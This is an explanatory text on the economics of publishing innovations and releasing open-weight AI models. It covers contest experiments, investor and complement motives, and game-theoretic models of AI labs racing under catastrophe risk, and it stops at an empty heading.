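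In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested how seeing other people's unfinished work changes what competitors try. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, and randomly assigned them to three groups of almost equal size and skill. Each group had two weeks to write an algorithm to analyse genetic sequences quickly and accurately, with $2,000 in prizes.

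In the closed group, participants could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In the open group, they could read every submission immediately, and half of the prize money went to the people whose work the best entrants said they had used. The third group followed the closed group's rules for the first week and the open group's rules for the second.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
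|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Open results made people work less, try fewer approaches and do better. Participants in the open group reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the closed group, and their submissions clustered more heavily on a few approaches. These were good approaches, in that every open submission used one whose best score anywhere in the experiment was above the median.

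Some of the drop in variety must come from the drop in effort. The open group tried more approaches per submission, about one for every five, compared with about one for every twelve in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that they can't fully separate the two causes. Each arrangement also had only one trial, so an early submission could by chance have led the whole open group toward a good approach or kept it on a bad one. The steady progression across the three groups makes pure luck less likely.

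The experiment is less encouraging for a leader than for the group. The best score was 71 in the closed group and 100 in the open group, while the score needed to be in the top tenth was 47 in the closed group and 94 in the open group. The leader's margin over its closest competitors was therefore 24 points in the closed group but only 6 in the open group, where everyone copied the front-runners. However, nobody in the open group could choose not to share, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the leader publishes.

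### Convergence in AI research

AI developers have converged on some published ideas. Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and most leading language models since then, including OpenAI's GPT series, have used some version of it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped widening, and that companies' papers covered a narrower range than universities' did.

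The pattern has continued. Within six months of OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI had all released models that reason at length before answering. In July 2025 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2, whose architecture largely follows the one DeepSeek had published for V3 seven months earlier.

Benchmarks and shared software also influence what rivals work on. A public test lets every laboratory compare itself with the others, which rewards work on whatever the test measures. Shared software makes published methods easy to try, while a researcher with an unusual design may have to write much of the code from scratch. But the publisher isn't always a competitor. Academic researchers with no rival product to protect released ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures that helped turn the field towards deep learning.

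Laboratories might have converged without any of these publications. They hire from the same pool of researchers and buy similar chips, which suit Transformers well, and they may have found independently that the same methods work best. Showing that a publication caused the convergence would require evidence that laboratories dropped other approaches after reading it, and counts of topics and lists of similar architectures don't provide that evidence.

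There is even less evidence that the publisher gained. Google did benefit from publishing the Transformer, because other laboratories published work that built on it. In 2022, for instance, researchers at Google's DeepMind corrected and extended a result from OpenAI's 2020 paper on how language models improve with size. But OpenAI also used the Transformer to build ChatGPT, and reached a mass market before Google did. Nobody can observe what Google would have earned if it had kept the design secret, or how soon someone else would have found it.

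DeepSeek's case fits the wait-and-copy argument poorly. DeepSeek published V3's architecture and released the model with open weights, a much larger disclosure than the 6 to 24 percent that helps the leader in the earlier example. For DeepSeek to gain from delay, Moonshot would have had to put off its own work until V3 appeared. But Moonshot had been building language models since 2023, and it used DeepSeek's design to make a direct competitor. A developer may have other reasons to release a model, such as attracting customers and encouraging others to build tools for it.

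## Free releases that pay through investors, users and other products

A developer that gives away its work may gain even if no rival quits, waits or changes direction. Rivals learn something from the release, which may lower the developer's chance of winning, p. But the release can also make it cheaper for the developer to raise money, or bring in income from another part of its business.

### Raising money on better terms

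A research firm usually knows more about its prospects than the investors it asks for money. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, model a firm that can convince investors only by revealing knowledge that its rivals can use. If it reveals nothing, it has to sell shares for less than their "intrinsic" value, as they put it in a 1980 abstract with the same title. It therefore reveals part of what it knows, which lets it raise money more cheaply but makes its rivals more likely to succeed.

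In the first example, the prize was 100, the cost was 35 and the leader had a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose the leader has no cash and must sell shares to raise the 35. Investors can't tell which of the two firms is ahead, so they give each a 50 percent chance and value the leader at 50 instead of 60. The leader has to sell 70 percent of its shares, and its original owners keep 30 percent of a firm worth 60, or 18. If investors had known the leader's true chance, the owners' stake would have been worth 25.

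Now the leader publishes enough to prove its position, and the publication closes half the gap (s = 0.5). The leader's chance of winning falls to 55 percent, but investors value it correctly, and its owners keep 55 − 35 = 20. They gain 2, even though the follower stays in the race with a better chance of winning.

More generally, let p_i be the investors' estimate of the leader's chance if it stays silent, and p′ its true chance after publishing. Publishing benefits the original owners only if

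(p − p′)W < c(p/p_i − 1).

The left side is what they lose to the rival, and the right side is what they lose by selling shares too cheaply. In the example the right side is 7, so the leader gains by publishing if s is below 0.7. A leader that can pay half the cost from its own cash sells fewer underpriced shares, so it gains by publishing only if s is below 0.35. A leader that stays silent can't raise the money at all if investors put its chance below 35 percent.

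Investors, like rivals, may read silence as weakness. If they expect every leader to publish, they will assume a silent firm has the follower's 40 percent chance. A silent leader's owners would keep only 7.5, so they would rather publish, even if that closed the whole gap and left them with 15. If nobody had expected leaders to publish, they would have had 18.

Hall and Lerner (2009) review the evidence on this problem in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* and conclude that small and new innovative firms pay a lot for outside capital, while the evidence for large firms is mixed. They also think fuller disclosure does little to solve the problem, because firms withhold information for fear of imitation. In surveys they cite, imitating a manufacturer's invention costs 50 to 75 percent as much as developing the original, so even a published idea may not be cheap to copy.

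A start-up that wants to sell its idea instead of developing it faces a similar choice. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao 2002), a seller publishes part of its know-how to show two competing buyers how good the rest is, and they then bid for it. A buyer profits only if it succeeds and the other fails. Suppose that profit is 100, each buyer has a 50 percent chance of success on its own, and the full know-how would raise the winning bidder's chance to 80 percent. If the buyers knew this without any disclosure, each would bid up to 30. If the seller has to prove it by publishing enough to raise both buyers to 60 percent, each will bid only up to 20 for what remains. Sellers with more of their own money at stake can convince buyers with a smaller disclosure, so a seller who has spent everything on research is in a poor position to sell the result.

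An AI start-up may be able to convince investors more easily by letting them try its model through a website, without showing them the weights or the training method. Rivals can try it too, and may use its answers for distillation, but they learn less than they would from a full release. Bhattacharya and Ritter's argument therefore explains demonstrations and test scores better than it explains open weights, unless investors care how many people build on the model.

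### Selling something else

Economists call two products complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cloud computing and chips are complements to AI models, because customers need them to run the models. A company that sells cloud computing or chips may therefore profit when models become cheap, even if it paid to develop one of those models.

Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of 20 from selling access to its model and 80 from cloud computing. If it releases the weights, it loses 15 of the 20, because many customers run the model elsewhere. But if cheaper AI raises its cloud profit by 25 percent, it gains 20, and its total profit rises by 5. A developer with an equally good model and no other business would lose the 15.

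The company's gain depends on who gets the extra cloud business, since customers can run a free model on anyone's machines. If the release adds 30 to the cloud industry's profits and the company collects a third of that, it gains 10 and should have kept its model closed. A company can keep more of the gain by giving away something that works best with its own product. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) cites TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI models, which Google designed to work easily with its own AI chips. Developers who learned TensorFlow had a reason to rent those chips through Google's cloud.

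A company that sells advertising can also benefit by using the model to improve the services that carry the ads. It wants the model to get better quickly and doesn't need to charge for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would build generative AI into all its products and that he did not expect its Llama models to earn much in the near term.

### When outsiders improve the model

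*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a technology company that owns some of the applications that could use a language model, while outside producers own the rest. The company's model is better than the best free one. In each period, the company either opens its model permanently or keeps it closed for another period and sets a price for access. The producers then choose a model and use computing power to fit it to their applications, which also improves the model for the next period. Everyone's work improves the company's model if it is open, but only the company's own work improves it if it is closed. Outsiders who use the free model then improve that one instead.

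A company that opens its model gives up access fees in return for faster improvement. Habibi finds that a company does this only if its lead over the free alternative is below a threshold, because customers will pay little for a model that is only slightly better.

In a much simpler version, each point of lead earns the company 2 in fees, and opening the model would bring 5 points of improvement from outsiders, each worth 4 to the company's own applications. Opening is worth 20, so the company should open if its lead is less than 10 points. If outsiders contributed half as much, the threshold would fall to 5 points. If instead the company owned a quarter as many applications, the threshold would fall to 2.5 points.

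This is why small developers in Habibi's model tend to stay closed. Very large ones do too, because they own most of the applications, make most of the improvements themselves and gain little from outside help. Mid-sized companies are the most willing to open their models, and Habibi argues that language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies count as mid-sized.

By the same reasoning, companies have a stake in how well the open community works. A company with a small lead would gain by supporting that community, while a company with a large lead would gain by weakening it, for instance by lobbying for restrictions. A closed company also has reason to charge less than the price that would maximize its immediate revenue, because customers who leave over price may help improve the free model.

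Habibi compared 86 language models and found the pattern that the threshold implies. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge scored out of 100. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit developers with similar leads. These findings are correlations, and Habibi had to estimate some of the scores.

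The assumption about outside help is harder to defend. After Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, language-model researchers increased their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by 40 to 140 percent compared with programmers outside AI. But their activity was already rising before the release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. Habibi's estimates from the days before GPT-4 were smaller but still substantial.

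Even if LLaMA caused the increase, the researchers may not have been improving Meta's model. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million open-source software projects with a similar number of open AI models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They found that 98.91 percent of the people who contributed directly to the models belonged to the organization that published the model or worked for Hugging Face. Outsiders mostly adapted models for their own purposes without sending anything back. A developer can still learn from what they publish, but so can its rivals. Outside help is therefore probably worth less to the developer than experience with ordinary open-source software would suggest, so the developer would stop benefiting from open release at a smaller lead over its rivals.

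### When reputation replaces sales

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a free competitor. A "generalist" firm has a general-purpose model that a "specialist" firm can adapt to a particular field. After a regulator announces its rules, the two firms agree on how to share revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes the improvement cheaper and moves the cost of running the model to the specialist, but the generalist gives up its share of the revenue and gains only the benefits of a better reputation.

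Suppose the generalist would get half the revenue from a closed model, running a model costs 10 percent of revenue, and the reputation from a fully open model is worth 80 percent of the revenue it generates. Revenue equals the model's final performance. The specialist adds 0.45 to the performance of a fully open model but next to nothing if the model is almost completely closed. The generalist does best by opening a model whose performance starts below 0.6 and keeping a better one closed, since a strong model sells well without the specialist's help.

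The result depends heavily on the value of reputation. If reputation were worth 50 percent of revenue instead of 80, the generalist would open only a model that started below 0.25. A penalty on closed models would make opening more attractive. Nobody has measured what this reputation is worth, so the economic model is more useful for explaining why weaker AI models tend to be open than for predicting what a particular developer will do.

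### When customers may switch later

In both of these economic models, openness reduces the developer's current income. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers what openness costs the developer later, when a rival arrives. An established developer first sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. A customer, called the deployer, then decides how much work to put into adapting the model for its own users. In the second period, a new developer offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer either switches or stays.

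Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But the published tools and technical details also make it easier to adapt the newcomer's model. Against this, the deployer has learned from experience how to get the best out of the first model, and it loses that advantage if it switches. It stays if

strength of learning × use in the first period ≥ openness.

The following results use one of Xu and colleagues' sets of figures, with three values for the strength of learning:

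| Strength of learning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Openness (share of the maximum) | 100% | 22% | 86% |
| Deployer's choice in the second period | Switches | Stays | Stays |
| Established developer's total profit | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, the developer can't profitably keep the customer, so it opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go. When learning is somewhat stronger, the developer becomes more secretive to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee, and the customer gains so much experience that the developer can be open again and still keep it. An outsider who saw only the model's openness could easily confuse a developer that expects to lose its customers with one that expects to keep them.

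The developer would open fully in every case if it expected no later rival. If customers could take their experience with them to another model, they would be harder to keep. If a law required full openness, the developer in the last column could no longer keep the customer. It would raise its fee to 2.5, and first-period use would fall by about 39 percent.

Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer pays the developer to run a model even when the model is open. Their example is Alibaba, which releases the weights of its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud. Their economic model leaves out customers who download the weights and pay Alibaba nothing. It also treats the competing AI models as about equally capable, so it can't show whether a technical leader should be more open than a follower.

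### When others release anyway

Keeping a model closed only delays everyone else until they obtain something as good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this delay as a waiting time with a constant hazard. A rival or attacker might develop a substitute, steal one, distill one or download one that another laboratory has released, and the hazards of these routes add up, as competing firms' hazards do in Loury's model. A rival working alone might need two years on average, but if another laboratory might also release a similar model, at a rate of one a year, the average wait falls to eight months.

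Commey focuses mainly on security. In an illustrative case, skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. A year after the developer's decision, 39 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack one, so withholding the model would delay a larger share of defenders. This comparison doesn't settle whether to release, because casual attackers have few alternatives and would gain almost the full benefit of a free model. Commey also finds that the best policy depends strongly on the values assumed. A laboratory's own interests are a poor guide, since it may keep a model closed to protect its revenue or release one whose misuse harms other people.

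The same reasoning applies to profits. The cloud company in the earlier example loses 15 a year in access fees by releasing its model and gains 20 a year from cloud computing. If nobody else would release a similar model for two years, releasing gains it about 10 in all. If someone else will probably do so in eight months, it gains only about 3.3, because that release would have ended the fees and made models cheap anyway. A company that only wants models to be cheap can let another developer pay for them. A company has a stronger reason to release its own model if it wants to build its reputation or have developers adopt its designs as a standard.

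### What developers have released

Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 under a non-commercial licence, and allowed commercial use of Llama 2 from July 2023. It published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model. But Foster notes that the Llama licence was free only for companies with fewer than 700 million users, and banned using the model's output to train other language models. These terms let Meta give the model to almost everyone while withholding it from its largest competitors and making distillation a breach of contract.

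Meta's reasons for releasing Llama fit the arguments about complements fairly well. Zuckerberg said open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier to bring new ideas into Meta's products. Meta also told businesses they could customize the models, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. It said the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that Meta would benefit if many people used its models.

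In April 2026, however, Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a developer interface, without releasing the weights. Meta still had the advertising business that was supposed to make openness profitable, so that business alone can't explain whether it releases weights. In Habibi's model, Meta would withhold the weights if its AI were far enough ahead of the free alternatives. Meta may also have wanted to charge for access, or have seen that other companies were now supplying free models. All three explanations fit the change, and choosing among them would require evidence about how Meta decided.

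OpenAI sells access to its models and has kept its best ones closed. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two smaller models with open weights and few legal restrictions. The larger one can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Google has also released small Gemma models while keeping its flagship models closed. Foster compares such releases to the free versions of other digital products, which attract users who may later pay for the full service. The releases also fit the economic models of Habibi and of Qiu and colleagues, because a developer loses few sales by giving away a model much weaker than the one it sells.

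Of the Chinese releases, Alibaba's are the easiest to explain, because it sells the computing power that Qwen users need. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. But DeepSeek has no comparable cloud business, and R1 was its best model when it released the weights in January 2025. R1 was also far better at reasoning than most open models of the time, so Habibi's threshold suggests that DeepSeek should have kept it closed. DeepSeek may have expected little revenue from foreign customers, or valued the reputation more than that revenue. R1's licence let anyone use the model commercially and train other models on its output, so DeepSeek didn't keep the protections that Meta had kept for Llama.

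Moonshot can still earn money from Kimi K3 after releasing its weights. It began selling access to the model on July 16, 2026, and released the weights 11 days later. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Most users will therefore pay someone to run it for them. Moonshot can compete for that business, as Alibaba does in the economic model by Xu and colleagues, but so can other companies with enough chips.

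Developers have mostly released open weights when their models were behind the best closed ones, usually by some months. Even DeepSeek's R1 came out after OpenAI's o1. A follower gives up less revenue than a leader would by releasing its weights, and it may also take customers from the leader, much as a follower in a patent race can publish to devalue the leader's patent. Leaders have rarely released their best models, so past releases provide little evidence about whether a leader would gain from doing so.

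Developers don't usually mention being behind in their public statements. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. A follower has good reason to want both, so the argument may be sincere as well as profitable. Warnings about the dangers of open models from developers that keep theirs closed may also be both. In Habibi's model, a company with a large lead would profit from limits on open models whether or not it believed the warning.

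## Publishing when the race could end in a shared disaster

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a competitor is losing. Some technologies could also cause a disaster that leaves nobody with a prize. A leader then has to consider how publishing will affect both its rivals' speed and their caution.

Let D be the probability of disaster if the leader stays silent and D′ the probability if it publishes. A leader that gets nothing when a rival wins gains by publishing only if

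(1 − D′)p′W′ − c′ > (1 − D)pW − c.

The leader in the first example has a 60 percent chance of winning 100 at a cost of 35. If there is also a 20 percent chance of disaster, its expected net gain is 13. Publishing enough to close half the gap lowers its chance of winning to 55 percent, so the leader gains by publishing only if this also brings the chance of disaster below about 13 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether publishing makes a disaster more or less likely. The effect depends largely on whether the leader publishes its findings (a method disclosure) or only its progress (a capability disclosure).

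### When teams know each other's capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team starts with a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, the losers' payoff depends on the enmity between teams. They get 0.5 at half enmity and nothing at full enmity.

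Suppose two teams have full enmity, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A leader with a capability of 1.6 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose both teams learn how capable each of them is. If the follower is at 1.4, it can overtake by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's, and it will do so as long as that leaves it any chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If the follower is at 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to zero. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

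Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows where it stands, because a team then gains too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile. Sharing all information with every team raises the risk of disaster in the first row and lowers it in the second. When there is less enmity between teams, a follower has less reason to take risks to overtake, so a leader that can see its lead can protect it while giving up less safety.

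In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Each extra point of performance multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^m, where m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99 percent chance if m is 10. They expect m to be high when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers must still search widely for something that works.

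As before, when capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge usually makes the race safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues' result for bitter rivals therefore depends partly on their assumption that a small lead settles the race.

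The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. In 1947, *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. The news that might have reassured the United States, the leader in that race, was about Germany's program, so the United States could not have published it.

### Findings that narrow the lead

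Publishing findings changes the gap between developers. Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if every developer has the same algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front near the end of the race.

Publishing could narrow a leader's lead and so remove two options that a more comfortable lead would allow. One is to pause. If making an AI system safe takes six months of work that can start only once the rest of the system is finished, a leader with a two-month lead can't finish that work without falling behind. The other is to accept a safety method that worsens performance, for instance by making the system run a hundred times slower. Bostrom also sees a benefit in openness, because it would make a small group less likely to monopolize advanced AI.

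Under the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with full enmity and a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it publishes findings that close half the gap, its lead and safety level both fall to 0.15. It still wins the race, but the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 85 percent and its expected payoff halves.

A follower that catches up may also start using the technology. In the model of competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A publication with a large s could let it do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser can contribute more to the disaster.

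### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much risk a month's delay would have to remove before a competing AI laboratory would accept the delay. The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

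A laboratory's expected payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (pW + B).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, where H is the total hazard from all laboratories over the takeoff period. The second is the discount for waiting, where T is the number of months the laboratory takes and r is the monthly discount rate. In the last factor, W and p have their usual meanings, and B is what the laboratory is worth without the prize.

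Three more symbols describe the competition. N is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of their total value, W/(W + NB), and κ measures how much an early finish helps. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^κ.

Let V be the hazard that the industry would avoid if every laboratory took a month longer. Delay gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous, but also adds a month of exposure to current ones. In Gan's main case, V is positive and falls as laboratories slow down.

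Suppose all N laboratories are level and one of them considers taking a month longer.

1. It causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes V/N. This raises its expected payoff by a proportion V/N.
2. It receives everything a month later, which costs it a proportion r.
3. Its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N², because its rivals gain a month on it. Multiplying by W and dividing by the laboratory's total value, (W + NB)/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.

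The laboratory accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If a common rule slows every laboratory equally, the delay removes all of V and doesn't change any laboratory's chance of winning. The laboratories then gain from another month of delay whenever V ≥ r.

Gan's main case assumes three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. At that κ, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 2.5. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay on its own only if the same delay at every laboratory would lower that chance to about 73 percent. Under a common rule, a month's delay would be acceptable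 if it lowered the chance to 74.9 percent.

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 8.3 | 18 months | 75% |
| Laboratories choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.75 | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate and the prize's share, then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and only the other two rows are predictions.

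If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8 percent. If the chance in a race is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the assumed speed. The model also leaves out the income laboratories earn from customers during the race. Under the common rule, they would use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, which is hard to imagine for companies that need better models to keep their customers.

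### When every laboratory publishes everything

Gan finds that if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. They would all work from a single shared frontier, which would advance with their average research effort.

If a laboratory cuts its research by enough to delay this frontier by a month, its rivals are delayed by a month too. Its chance of winning therefore stays at 1/N, and the contest term, κ(N − 1)π, disappears. The delay also removes all of V, instead of one Nth of it, because everyone's models arrive later. The laboratory still loses r by waiting, so it accepts the delay if V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule.

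Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions about openness because they make different assumptions about whether a laboratory can still get ahead. In Gan's ideal case, no laboratory can, so none gains by hurrying and the race ends. Bostrom fears that openness will intensify the race because he has in mind developers that share most of what they know but can still win by skipping a safety step.

Gan's own formula for the contest suggests that partial openness could be worse than none. With two laboratories, a month's head start adds about κp(1 − p) to a laboratory's chance of winning, where p is its current chance. The gain is 1.2 percentage points if their chances are 80 and 20 percent, and 1.9 points if publications make their chances equal, so both then have more to gain from speed.

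Real publication would fall short of the ideal in several ways:

- **Delay.** A laboratory that publishes its findings three months late keeps a three-month head start. Against two level rivals, that raises its chance of winning from 33 to about 38 percent, so part of the contest returns.
- **Private research.** A laboratory that holds back some of its work can use everyone else's findings and add its own, which again rewards speed.
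- **Foreign rivals.** A laboratory abroad can read what the others publish and publish nothing itself. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, and notes that laboratories that published only to each other would also need a way to keep foreigners out.

Every laboratory therefore has a reason to break the arrangement, and it can do so just by publishing a little late. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the laboratory was still checking a finding or hiding it.

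### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built. The outcome depends on whether each firm can see that the other has stopped, and neither needs the other's findings.

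Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Continuing raises a firm's future profits at some rate but puts all of them at risk at the hazard rate. In one example, the hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year (continuously compounded). While the firms are level, continuing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 80 percent a year, partly by taking business from its rival. The hazard rate reaches 80 percent after about three and a half years, and both firms stop. If one stops then, the other sees it and stops too, because it has nothing left to gain by continuing.

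There is also a minimum, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress, which is about 1.9 years in the example. Even with perfect observation, competition can push the technology well past that point.

Now suppose one firm stops and its rival notices only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps improving, so the firm that stopped loses business to it and remains exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

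In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, racing makes a firm's own profits grow by 50 percent a year and its rival's shrink by 25 percent a year. The discount rate is 10 percent a year, and disaster strikes after a year on average if anyone keeps racing. Endless racing is a possible outcome only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If both firms stop safely, each earns the equivalent of ten times a year's current profit, compared with only about 1.2 times if they race endlessly. A firm therefore gains by stopping even if the chance that its rival notices before disaster strikes is only about 6 percent.

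With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. They may therefore overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

### Why faster detection can first hurt

Those results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop whatever happens. Suppose a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. With the same figures as before, its options are worth the following, in multiples of a year's current profit:

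| Average time to notice a stop | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the same moment as a rational rival | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Let the rival stop, and follow once the news arrives | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first, and hope the rival follows | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Never stop | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If a firm takes three years to notice that its rival has stopped, an agreement to stop together can hold, because each firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait that long for proof. But if each firm expects the other to keep racing, neither will stop first, so endless racing is also possible.

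Once it takes a year to notice that a rival has stopped, each firm does better to wait for proof of the other's stop before stopping itself, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worse for a firm than never stopping, so two rational firms race until disaster strikes.

At three months, a firm does better by stopping first than by never stopping, so endless racing is no longer certain. But in the model, two rational firms still have up to a 56 percent chance of racing forever, each waiting for the other to stop.

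These outcomes correspond to Fudenberg and Koh's three levels of trust. With low trust, no firm stops. With medium trust, firms may stop together or race forever. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first. Faster detection lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first but raises the trust firms need to stop together, which is why cutting detection time from three years to one does harm in the example.

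More trust makes an endless race much less likely. If each firm sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, and it takes a year to notice that a rival has stopped, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 1.5 percent.

The results also depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems remain dangerous, firms have a reason to stop only if the hazard is growing. Firms would face a constant hazard, however severe, whether or not they stopped.

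### Progress that stays inside the company

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months later, lets firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a racing firm, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

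Firms often have more capable AI systems internally than they have released. In one version of the model, rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that had agreed to pace could use the lag to race in secret. Its rival would start racing too after finding out, but the first firm would keep the lead it had built.

The equations give the longest lag at which pacing can last. In a made-up case, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. A year of racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year.

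| Hazard per year while capability is ahead of safety | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag at which pacing can last | None | 14 months | 4.5 years | Any |

If the hazard is 10 percent, firms race no matter how visible their work is, because the extra profit outweighs the risk. If it is 30 percent, a firm would rather pace even if its rival could never catch it cheating. Between those levels, the choice can depend on visibility. At 15 percent, firms stop pacing if they can hide their work for more than 14 months, which is long enough to build a lead worth seven months of racing.

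*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, work inside the company. This makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so if both firms expect a race, they will race even when they can see each other's progress.

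This view of published progress is much more favourable than Armstrong and colleagues'. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by choosing a lower one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and a firm that slows down may get something in return.

### What one leader can gain alone

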